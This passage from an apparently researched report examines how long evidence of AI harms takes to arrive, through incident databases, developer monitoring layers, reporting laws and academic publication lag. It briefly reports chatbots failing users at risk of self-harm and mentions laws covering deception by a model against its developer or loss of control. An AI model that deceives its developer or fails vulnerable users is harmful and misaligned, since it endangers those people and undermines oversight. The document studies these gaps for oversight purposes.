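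The date of the peak also suggests that AI was not the only cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by February 2026. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so it cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports, from an analysis with the Budget Lab at Yale, that the mix of occupations across the US labour market stayed broadly stable in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. This is consistent with the payroll study, which also found no economy-wide displacement, because losses among 22-to-25-year-olds in some occupations would hardly change the national mix.

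In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, than in the previous four summers. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The results were the same when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking.

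Both findings could be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is employed, yet is missing from the payroll of an exposed occupation. And if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with those years would understate its effect. Still, a 19% shortfall among young workers in the most exposed jobs ought to make it harder for graduates to find work of any kind, but unemployment figures do not show that so far.

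The disagreement is partly about when AI became good enough to replace junior staff. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year in which firms used it widely enough for an effect on graduates to be detectable. If they are right, something else must have caused much of the gap that opened in 2023 and 2024. If the gap keeps widening now that AI is far more capable, it will be harder to dismiss AI as one of the causes. According to EuroZprávy.cz's *Nahradí AI lidské zaměstnance*, ADP's research group reported in November 2026 that employment in exposed jobs had fallen 3.4% in a year among people aged 26 to 30. That could mean the effect is spreading, or only that the smaller groups hired since 2022 are getting older.

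Researchers have responded mainly by measuring more often. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks the payroll trends on its *Canaries dashboard* and updates the main results monthly.

### Slow harms and unmeasured ones

In the table below, a first signal counts even if nobody looked at it until later. The last column gives the time from wide use to the first controlled or population evidence.

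| Case | Wide use | First signal | First controlled or population evidence | Response | Time to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health-risk algorithm** | 2013 or earlier | The first scores | October 2019 | Maker tests a less biased version (2019) | About 6 years or more |
| **Epic sepsis model** | December 2018 or earlier | The first months of alerts | June 2021 | Epic revises the model (2022) | At least 30 months |
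| **Colonoscopy skills** | November–December 2021, at four clinics | Detection rates by March 2022 | August 2025 | Calls for randomised trials | 44 months |
| **Entry-level jobs** | November 2022 | Vacancy data from the third quarter of 2023 | August 2025 | Monthly tracking (2026) | 33 months |
| **Chatbots and mental health (GPT-4o)** | May 2024 | Messages allegedly flagged from December 2024 | March 2025 | GPT-5 update (October 2025); GPT-4o removed from ChatGPT (February 2026) | 10 months |

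The two hospital algorithms had almost no latent period, and the colonoscopy effect, if it is real, had a latent period of at most about three months. In all three cases, the clinics or hospitals already had the records they needed to check the systems. Waiting longer before judging these systems would have helped only if somebody had used the time to check them.

Entry-level employment is the clearest example of a slow harm, because the number of young workers falls only gradually after firms cut hiring. ADP's payroll records arrive every month, and someone who had sorted them by age and occupation in 2024 would probably have seen young workers' employment starting to fall behind in occupations exposed to AI. The gap would have been smaller then, and even harder to separate from the effects of high interest rates and the pandemic. Earlier measurement would therefore have revealed the possible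 harm sooner, but probably wouldn't have confirmed that AI was the cause, which remains unconfirmed in December 2026.

Chatbots have the shortest time to evidence in the table, but only because a four-week trial counts as evidence. That trial could detect only changes that appeared within a month, but the harms in the lawsuits followed many months of use. To find out how often such harms occur, researchers would have to follow chatbot users for a year or more and compare them with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. If researchers had started such a study when GPT-4o came out, they could have had a first year of results by May 2025, three months before GPT-5 replaced it.

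## How much delay do incident reports and monitoring add?

Public reports of AI incidents can appear within a day or take years. Since 2021 the median delay for deepfakes in the AI Incident Database has been one day, while self-driving incidents took 170 days on average. Developers' own monitors can react within seconds, but people found more than a third of the faults in Microsoft's generative AI services. New laws will require developers to report serious incidents within days of noticing them, but do not limit how long a developer may take to notice.

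### How late incidents reach a public database

The AI Incident Database collects news reports and public submissions about harms and near misses. Abraham and colleagues measured the time between each incident and the reports about it. For 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, the delay averaged 170 days.

A few very late reports can raise the average delay, so the shape of the distribution matters too. Abraham and colleagues found that a *log-normal* distribution fitted the delays better than two alternatives. In this distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so most delays are short but a few are extremely long. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 2.59 and a mean of 2.84, so the median delay is e^2.84, or about 17.

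The paper gives no unit for these numbers, but it is almost certainly days, as in the 170-day average. The unit can't be months, because if half of all delays were at least 17 months, the average would be at least eight and a half months, or about 260 days.

With days as the unit, half of the delays on the fitted curve fall between 3 and 98 days, about 12% are longer than a year, and 4% are longer than five years. The average of the whole curve is e^(2.84 + 2.59²/2), or about 490 days. This is nearly three times the reported figure, partly because Abraham and colleagues discarded delays of more than five years. Cutting the curve off at five years lowers its average to about 110 days, which is below the reported figure. The curve also fits the longest delays badly. It implies that the longest 5% exceed three years, but in the actual data the longest 5% start at about six months. The median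 of 17 days is therefore a rough guide, and the curve's estimates of long delays are not very reliable.

The 170-day average may also overstate how long the public waited for the first news. The 75 incidents have 565 reports between them. If the average includes all 565, an article about a court verdict three years after a crash counts as a three-year delay, even if a local newspaper covered the crash the next morning.

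Deepfake reports arrive much faster. Among incidents since 2021, the average delay was 17 days, and 97.7% entered the database within four months. Many incidents from before 2019 took several years because people discovered them in retrospect. The later reports are probably faster largely because a fake video of a politician is news as soon as somebody recognises it. These figures cover only incidents that reached the database, so a voice-cloning scam that no journalist hears about does not lengthen the average.

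Even moderate delays are long compared with the current time between model releases. The median time between OpenAI's main models is 56 days. If reports about chatbots had the same distribution of delays as reports about self-driving vehicles, about a third would appear more than 56 days after the incident.

Late reports also make the recent past look safer than it was, because some incidents haven't been reported yet. Epidemiologists correct for this by *nowcasting*. If past delays suggest that only a fifth of last month's cases have been reported, they multiply the count by five. Abraham and colleagues applied this correction to the last four months of their deepfake data and the last six months of their self-driving data. The method needs a record of past delays, so it is least reliable for new kinds of harm.

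### Comparing the database with California's crash records

California offers a rare way to check how much a news-based database misses. Companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision to the state within ten days, whether or not it makes the news. Abraham and colleagues compared the state's collision records with the database over 85 months ending in February 2025. Each month, the database listed between zero and four incidents, while the state records listed up to 22 collisions.

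A small sample can still be useful if it rises and falls with the real total, but this one barely did. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they moved together perfectly and 0 means they were unrelated. Shifting the database by two months to allow for late reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, still not statistically significant, so delay explains little of the mismatch.

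Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", first using the database and then using the state's records. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months and no month fell into that category based on the state's records. But only 13 of the other 39 months matched.

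The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database also covers incidents outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervisor, while the state's records include minor bumps that no newspaper would mention. Still, a count based on news reports can be badly misleading. In October 2023 the self-driving company Cruise suspended its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Self-driving incidents in the database became slightly more frequent over the next six months, perhaps because the press was paying attention, though the rise was small enough to be chance. Somebody relying on the database would have had no sign that the roads had become safer.

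Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret the database using what they know about where companies operate. They did this themselves and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. The approach is sensible, but their example is a weak test of it because they already knew how events had turned out, which an expert in 2022 would not have known.

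### When incidents rise but each use becomes safer

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates exposure and harm per unit of exposure in two successive periods to distinguish more dangerous systems from more widely used ones. It uses these estimates together to assign one of four labels.

| | Harm per use rises | Harm per use falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
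| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

If the data are too poor to tell, the label is "unclassifiable".

In the main example, self-harm, chatbots failed at-risk US users in an estimated 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which US users raised suicide or self-harm grew from about 4 million to 12 million. Failures rose by two thirds, but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to 12, so someone who looked only at the database would think the problem had become six times worse, even though each such conversation had probably become safer.

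This case is labelled "mitigating" even though there were 1.6 million more failures than in the previous year. The label is also uncertain. Of the simulations that allowed for errors in the estimates, 59% produced "mitigating", 32% "unclassifiable" and 10% "escalating".

Even those percentages depend on generous assumptions. The estimates apply OpenAI's October 2025 figure for conversations about suicide, 0.15% of weekly users, to every chatbot in both years, so the exposure figures mostly reflect growth in users. The failure rates come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests and are probably much too high. The direction of the trend is more believable than the totals, because an error that affects both years equally cancels out when they are compared.

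This kind of analysis is also slow, because a comparison of 2024 with 2025 cannot be completed until 2025 is over, and by then the models have changed. The estimated failure rate was about 60% until July 2025, 20% after GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August, and 8% after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October. The annual rate of 33% does not describe any of these versions. The framework cannot reveal a harm that rises sharply and falls again within one year.

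Exposure to deliberate attacks is hard to count. Criminals do not disclose how often they try to deceive people with deepfakes, and few targets report failed attempts. The framework's developers could not classify either deepfake scams or AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### What monitors catch, and how soon

A developer can learn what its model is doing from its own monitoring, without waiting for news reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this monitoring as layers of fast filters, slower checks of whatever the filters flag, and searches of old logs. The searches are meant to find problems that the filters cannot recognise.

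The layers exist because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose again that a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day and harms someone in 100 of them. A fast filter that catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones, more than any team could read. If the second check dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the correct ones, staff have a manageable 81 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones to review. But the second check adds delay, and together the two layers miss 19 of the 100 harmful conversations. They also catch nothing if they haven't been switched on, as in Anthropic's hacking tests.

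Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 AI developers. Six clearly described monitoring their models' outputs, and six described a way for people to report problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace harm from products that other companies build on their models, or from content that has left their systems. Companies may do more than they publish, but customers and regulators can't easily tell.

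Other high-risk industries also collect *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. A near miss can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt, which would make detection latency zero or negative.

The best evidence on how well monitors work comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with an equal number from its other cloud services. The incidents date from June 2020 to February 2024.

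| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people, not monitors, found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to fix, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Generative AI incidents took 72% longer to fix. Microsoft withheld the actual times under its policy, so nobody outside the company can convert the last row into hours.

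Making a monitor more sensitive usually means that it misses fewer incidents but raises more false alarms. Microsoft's monitors for generative AI did worse than its other monitors on both measures, so changing their sensitivity alone would not have closed the gap. Many of them were adapted from tools for older kinds of software, and 46% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors found, compared with 74 elsewhere at Microsoft.

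Bad answers are especially hard for a conventional monitor to catch because they don't produce an error that a program can count, as a server crash does. The server completes the request normally even when the model's answer is nonsense, and often only the user can tell that anything is wrong.

Relying on people to find incidents also slowed the response. Engineers reassigned 14.3% of the incidents people reported to another team, compared with 9.3% of those that monitors found. A monitor's alert usually names the failing service and often links to repair instructions, while a customer may know only that the answers have become worse.

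Most of these incidents were not AI harms, meaning injury or loss to a person. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved slow or unavailable services and 36% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% concerned what the model produced or what its content filters let through. The time to fix also doesn't measure how long detection took, since a fault can exist for weeks before anyone opens a ticket. Microsoft has also had almost three years since then to improve its monitors. But if people had to find so many faults in services that engineers watch around the clock, monitors are unlikely to do better with harms that happen after the user has closed the app.

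### When the legal clock starts

Three laws set, or will soon set, deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to a public authority. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else as of May 2026.

| Law | Deadline | Clock starts when | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The provider becomes aware of the incident | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
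| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | No fixed event | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident | 1 January 2027 |

The *high-risk* systems in the first row include those that help to select job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control critical infrastructure. Article 73 contains the duty to report incidents involving them, and the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the duty's starting date. The EU then amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment postponed Sections 1 to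 3 of Chapter III to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those in products such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date arguably did not move. But Section 1 of Chapter III defines high-risk systems, and until it applies, it is hard to see which systems a provider would have to report on. Many older systems may never come under the duty because, according to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities have a separate rule.

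The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers of the largest models, which power the main chatbots and which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

All the fixed deadlines run from when the company learns of a problem. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, a provider of a high-risk system must report once it learns that the system may have caused serious harm, even if its investigation is still under way.

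A reporting deadline starts when a company recognizes a harm, so it doesn't limit how long detection takes. If a company takes 100 days to notice a harm, a 15-day deadline allows a total of 115 days between the harm and the report, and a 24-hour deadline would still allow 101. Anthropic published its account of the 2026 break-ins six days after finding the first three, but by then at least 91 days had passed since the earliest one.

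California's rule for self-driving cars is stricter because the ten-day deadline starts at the collision. A company that took three weeks to notice a crash would have broken the law. The rule works because a crash is sudden and the car's sensors record it, but no company could follow such a rule for a harm whose starting date nobody knows.

A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can even discourage it from searching its logs thoroughly, because each incident it finds brings a report and possibly an investigation. The EU partly addresses this by separately requiring companies to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale. The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendment kept this duty but replaced a planned compulsory template with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. Neither the monitoring duty nor the EU's code of practice for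 general-purpose models specifies how a company should analyse the data it collects, so a provider could comply and still miss a gradual harm.

The reports could at least show how long detection takes. The Commission's template for general-purpose models with systemic risk has providers state when an incident started, when it ended and when they detected it. Subtracting the start date from the detection date would give the approximate detection time for each incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the template does not define these dates, so an "end date" could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day people stopped suffering harm. The authorities also have no duty to combine or publish the reports, so researchers may never see the results.

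### Slow-acting harms outside the definitions

Reporting deadlines don't help when the law does not count a harm as an incident. SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", which include injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injuries or deaths from loss of control over a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. They also include catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. New York has adopted the same definition. If a chatbot contributed to one user's suicide after months of conversation, its developer would probably not have to report the death under either law. The developer would probably not have to report 100 such deaths in different households either, because they would not be a single incident.

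The EU's definition is broader. It covers cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A suicide that an AI system indirectly caused could therefore qualify. So could a hospital algorithm that gives Black patients less help than equally ill white patients, if it breaches their right to equal treatment.

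Other slow-acting harms fit poorly even there. If doctors become worse at finding growths because they have grown used to AI, the system has not malfunctioned, and the damage occurs when they work without it. A patient whose cancer appears years later would have no reason to connect it with the software. A firm that hires fewer graduates because of AI injures nobody and usually breaks no law. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would count only once it seriously harmed someone's health, which may be long after the dependence began.

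Public databases are biased towards acute events partly because of how they define incidents. The AIAAIC Repository, for example, defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which excludes gradual harm. The OECD's definition allows for a "series of events", but its monitor still depends on the news media.

Incident reporting is also harder when a harm appears only as a higher rate. If a chatbot doubled the number of suicides among its users, each death would be serious enough to report in the EU, but the provider might have no reason to suspect its product in any single case. It would become aware of the harm, and the reporting period would begin, only after somebody compared users with non-users. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count incidents when one model's harm is spread across many people is an unsolved problem. Until regulators settle it, a provider with such a comparison would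 not know whether it had one incident to report, thousands or none.

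## Why does research on a model often appear after its successor?

Research on an AI model often appears after the model's successor because a study can take two years or more, while OpenAI and Anthropic now replace their main models about every two months. Researchers also often choose a model that is already old. But few of the models they test have been retired by the time the paper comes out, so other scientists can usually still repeat the work for a while.

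### From question to publication

Researchers may settle on a study's question the day a model comes out or only after years of public debate, so this first stage has no typical length. The later stages are easier to time, although most of the figures come from medicine.

*Funding* usually takes most of a year. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) typically makes an award 8 to 20 months after the application deadline if the application succeeds the first time, according to its *Timelines & Due Dates*. NIAID's *Where to Check in an Opportunity for the Earliest Start Date* gives 10 to 12 months as the usual time from application to the start of a project.

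Ethics approval takes weeks or months. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* reports that the median wait for a decision on ordinary medical research was 98 days in 2019. Review can be faster in the US, where *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* found a median of 24 days at seven sites, which rose to 30 days after the sites changed how they reviewed a study's science.

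*Recruitment and data collection* take longer for some questions than for others. The MIT and OpenAI trial of chatbots and loneliness followed people for four weeks, and the Polish colonoscopy study compared two three-month periods. A study of a slow-acting harm has to run for at least as long as the harm takes to develop.

Analyzing results and writing them up can take many months. *Evaluation of Issues Affecting Time Between Study Completion, Manuscript Submission, Acceptance, and Publication in Medical Journals* cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers first submitted their main results a median of 10 months after completing the trial. Publication came 23 months after completion.

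*Review and publication* therefore took roughly another 13 months for those trials. *Biomedical journal speed and efficiency* (Wallach, Egilman and colleagues, 2018) reports shorter times from a survey of researchers who had published clinical studies in late 2016, with a median of five months from first submission to acceptance and seven months to publication. Only 21% of the researchers replied, and most of their papers were in less prestigious journals, often the first they had tried. Rejection can add a lot of time. The paper also cites an analysis of manuscripts rejected by one leading medical journal, most of which were published elsewhere after an average of 18 months.

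The table below applies these figures to an imaginary team that applied for a grant on 7 August 2025 to study GPT-5, which OpenAI released that day. It assumes three months for recruitment and data collection and uses the shorter estimate for review. The last two rows assume that OpenAI keeps releasing a main model every 56 days.

| Stage | Time | Dates | OpenAI's main releases during the stage |
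|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | 11 months | Aug 2025 – Jul 2026 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| **Ethics approval** | 1 month | Jul – Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 |
| **Recruitment and data collection** | 3 months | Aug – Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| **Analysis and writing** | 10 months | Nov 2026 – Sep 2027 | About five more |
| **Review and publication** | 7 months | Sep 2027 – Apr 2028 | About four more |

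The study would come out 32 months after GPT-5 did. OpenAI will retire GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, about five weeks after the last participant finishes. The team could collect its data before then, but it would have to run any extra tests a reviewer later requested on a different model.

Waiting for funding delays the evidence, but it doesn't necessarily make the model older at publication, because researchers can choose the model after they get the money. If this team waited until August 2026 to choose, it could test GPT-5.6, which would be 21 months old at publication. It could save another seven months by posting a *preprint*, a paper made public before peer review, on the day it submits to a journal.

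Many AI studies skip most of these stages. A team testing a model on a fixed set of exam questions needs no participants and little money, and can finish within weeks. But studies of how AI affects people, the kind that can confirm most slow-acting harms, usually need every stage.

### The Oxford study of health advice

On 9 February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial, led by the University of Oxford, of whether chatbots help people decide what to do about medical symptoms. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the design. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and decide whether to, for example, see a GP or go to hospital. Some used a chatbot, while a control group used their usual methods,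 such as a web search or their own judgement.

Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a study with 1,298 participants in Britain, ten scenarios and three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+). Given the scenarios directly, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

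The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. People often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Two participants described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain. The one who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models came out in the spring of 2024, GPT-4o last, on 13 May. The researchers posted a preprint in April 2025, so they must have run the experiment and written it up in less than a year. GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's main model then, although Meta had released Llama 4 earlier that month. The journal article appeared more than nine months later, 637 days after GPT-4o's release. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so GPT-4o had been superseded but not retired. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT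 four days after the article appeared, but developers can use it until January 2027.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* uses the study as an example of research that is already out of date when it is published, citing the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, who had pointed out which models it tested. Axios also dates Llama 4 to 2024, a year too early, which makes the study look slower than it was. The results were publicly available as a preprint for nearly half of the time between GPT-4o's release and the journal article.

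The criticism applies better to how people described the findings in 2026. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead medical practitioner, said that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That is a claim about AI in general, but the trial tested three models from 2024. The team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time, to see whether the results change.

### How old the tested models are

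GPT-4o was unusually old when the Oxford study was published in a journal, but not by a huge margin. Iacono audited 40 papers and reports published between July 2025 and July 2026 and calculated each one's *model age*, the time between the release of the newest model it tested and its publication.

| Type of record | Number | Median model age |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 25 | 395 days |
| Preprints | 14 | 56 days |
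| Laboratory report | 1 | 49 days |
| **All** | **40** | **281 days** |

The middle half of the records had model ages between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939 days. Iacono picked the records by hand to cover a wide range of subjects and coded them without a second person to check. The figures therefore describe only these 40 records, not how common old models are in AI research as a whole.

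Thirty-five of the 40 records included at least one model family that the developer had already superseded. That count would include a study that deliberately compared an old model with the newest one. The model ages, however, may make some studies look more current than they were, because Iacono measured from the newest model even when a study relied mainly on older ones.

Quick publication after acceptance cannot make up for earlier delays. One article appeared three days after the journal accepted it, but the newest model it tested was already about 287 days old. Journal articles and preprints cover different studies, so the large gap between the two groups can't be attributed to peer review alone. Some preprints also tested old models. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest models were 455 to 722 days old.

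Only three records clearly include updated evidence from rerunning some of the tests on a successor. A fourth includes a newer model but doesn't present it as an update. Rerunning a set of exam questions may take an afternoon, but the Oxford team would have needed another group of participants to repeat its trial. Switching models halfway through a trial would also be difficult, because early and late participants would have used different systems.

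### Slow studies or old models?

A larger study, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026), suggests that slow research may not be the main problem. It analysed 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026 and could estimate a model age for about half of them. The average age rose from about four months at the start of that period to 18 months at the end.

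The average age of the models studied was bound to rise, because ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023 and there were few older chatbots to study. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. They avoided a little over half of that increase by moving to newer models.

The models tested in randomised trials had a median age of 21 months, compared with three months in preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this gap has more to do with which models researchers choose than with how long trials take. Of the randomised trials, 62% tested only model families that the developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, the models in trials were no older than those in other studies.

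That last comparison is weak because it rests on 22 trials and because of how Bin Tareaf and colleagues classified the models. They dated each model family by its latest release before a trial's paper came out, regardless of which version the trial used, so a trial that spent two years on the original GPT-4 could look almost up to date. They also classed a family as discontinued if its last release came before 2024, even if it was current when the trial began. A team that started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and published in 2025 would fall into the discontinued group because its study was slow. The comparison therefore cannot separate slow research from a preference for old models.

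Measuring the gap at the time of testing avoids some of this difficulty. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education or science. Where possible, it compared the best model in each paper with the most capable one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. In the median paper, the best model was 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 7.9 points behind Claude Opus 4.5.

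However, most papers do not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate many of the dates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose their models more carefully, so the gap in the other papers could be larger. Either way, many researchers were behind before they submitted to a journal, and faster peer review would not have reduced that delay.

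A study can use a model that is worse than the best one available but has not been superseded. For example, a team that tests GPT-4o mini while GPT-4o is available has chosen a weaker model of about the same age. Gringras and Salahshoor do not know why researchers made these choices, but mention limited access to models as one possible reason. Cost is probably another, especially for studies that need thousands of answers.

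Review articles, which summarise earlier studies, lag further because their authors must wait for those studies to appear. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that reviews covered models about ten months older than those in ordinary studies. This matters because doctors and regulators often rely on reviews.

### Superseded at publication, retired later

Most models that researchers study are still available when the paper comes out. Wolfrath and colleagues looked at 5,242 biomedical papers whose abstracts mentioned specific models 8,931 times. The provider had retired the model before publication in only 2.9% of those mentions, but in 41.6% it had either already done so or was due to within two years after publication. In most of that 41.6%, other scientists could therefore still repeat the work with the same model when the paper came out, but would have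 at most two years to do so.

The share of papers published after a model's retirement varies a lot by model. Of 172 papers on Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 (33%) came out after Anthropic had retired it, and 43 of 101 papers (43%) on Gemini 1.5 Pro came out after Google had retired it. None of the 2,466 papers on GPT-4 came out after its retirement, because OpenAI kept it available until at least October 2026. GPT-4 had been superseded for years by then, and many of those papers therefore described an old model that anyone could still test.

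The 41.6% figure is probably too low now. Wolfrath and colleagues had no retirement date for GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,318 of the mentions, but OpenAI has since announced one. If all the papers on GPT-4o had appeared within two years of that date, the share would rise to 56%. Some appeared earlier, so the true share is between 41.6% and 56%.

Shorter service lives would leave other researchers less time to repeat published tests. The Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had a median service life of 412 days. If a journal article about a model with that service life appeared when the model was 395 days old, the median age in Iacono, other researchers would have 17 days to repeat the tests. Open-weight models avoid this problem because researchers can keep their own copies.

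### Data that companies keep and money that comes late

Anyone can pay to send questions to a chatbot, but only its developer can see what millions of people ask it and how they respond. OpenAI could estimate from its own records how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. An outside team would have to recruit volunteers or persuade users to share their conversations, which adds months and usually produces a much smaller sample. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies are particularly hard to study and regulate because they restrict access to the data needed to inform policy.

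A lack of money also slows research. In a *Science* paper summarised by the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias describe a cycle in which companies leave much of the safety research on their products to independent scientists, who have far fewer resources and often cannot get the data. Good causal evidence then arrives too late for governments to act on, so companies have little reason to pay for more of it. Orben and Matias add that some executives have allegedly refused to spend much on safety research without causal evidence, while also declining to fund that evidence.

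Grants for research on a new technology often become available only once the public is worried about it. By then, many people are using the model that caused the concern, and its successor may be close to release. Suppose a team decided to study GPT-4o after the California parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Funding usually takes 10 to 12 months, so the team could have started between June and August 2026. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February, so the team could no longer have observed ordinary users talking to it there. It could still have tested the model through the API, but only for another five to seven months.

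Institutions can move faster when they think a problem is urgent. In 2020, Dutch ethics committees decided on COVID-19 studies in a median of 10.5 days, compared with 98 days for ordinary research the year before. The 10.5-day median covers only 28 studies, and the committees could presumably put other work aside for them. Even so, much of the usual wait is evidently not needed for a proper review.

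### When nobody knows which model a study tested

Vague model names make it hard to tell how old the evidence is, though they don't slow research down. Only seven of the 40 records in Iacono's audit identified the exact version of a model. Many others gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot".

Dates are often missing too. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the test dates. Ko and colleagues had earlier found a share of 50.9% among 159 papers in leading medical journals. If a paper gives neither the model version nor the test date, readers cannot work out which model produced the results.

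Randomised trials usually provide the strongest evidence, but many don't specify the model version in their title or abstract. Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked for a version, a date or a similar detail in the titles and abstracts of papers that named a model. They found one in 50% of randomised trials and 83% of studies that compared models, though some trials may give the details in the full text. Across all types of study, the share rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026.

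Vague model names can also distort estimates of model age. Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped papers that mention ChatGPT with those that mention GPT-3.5, and gave the group a median age of two years. But ChatGPT was using GPT-4o by May 2024, so a 2025 paper that said only "ChatGPT" may have tested a much newer model than GPT-3.5. Part of the apparent lag could therefore come from vague naming.

Even careful researchers have trouble studying a model that is updated without a change of name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, so a three-month trial in the app would probably have spanned at least one. Researchers can at least compare results from before and after an announced update, but they may mistake the effect of an unannounced one for a change in the participants.

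Researchers can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of the model through the API. But participants would then use the model without ChatGPT's own instructions, filters and memory, which may affect whether it harms them. A team therefore often has to choose between testing the product people use and testing a fixed version that other scientists can identify and use to repeat the study.

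## When does evidence about an old model still apply to a new one?

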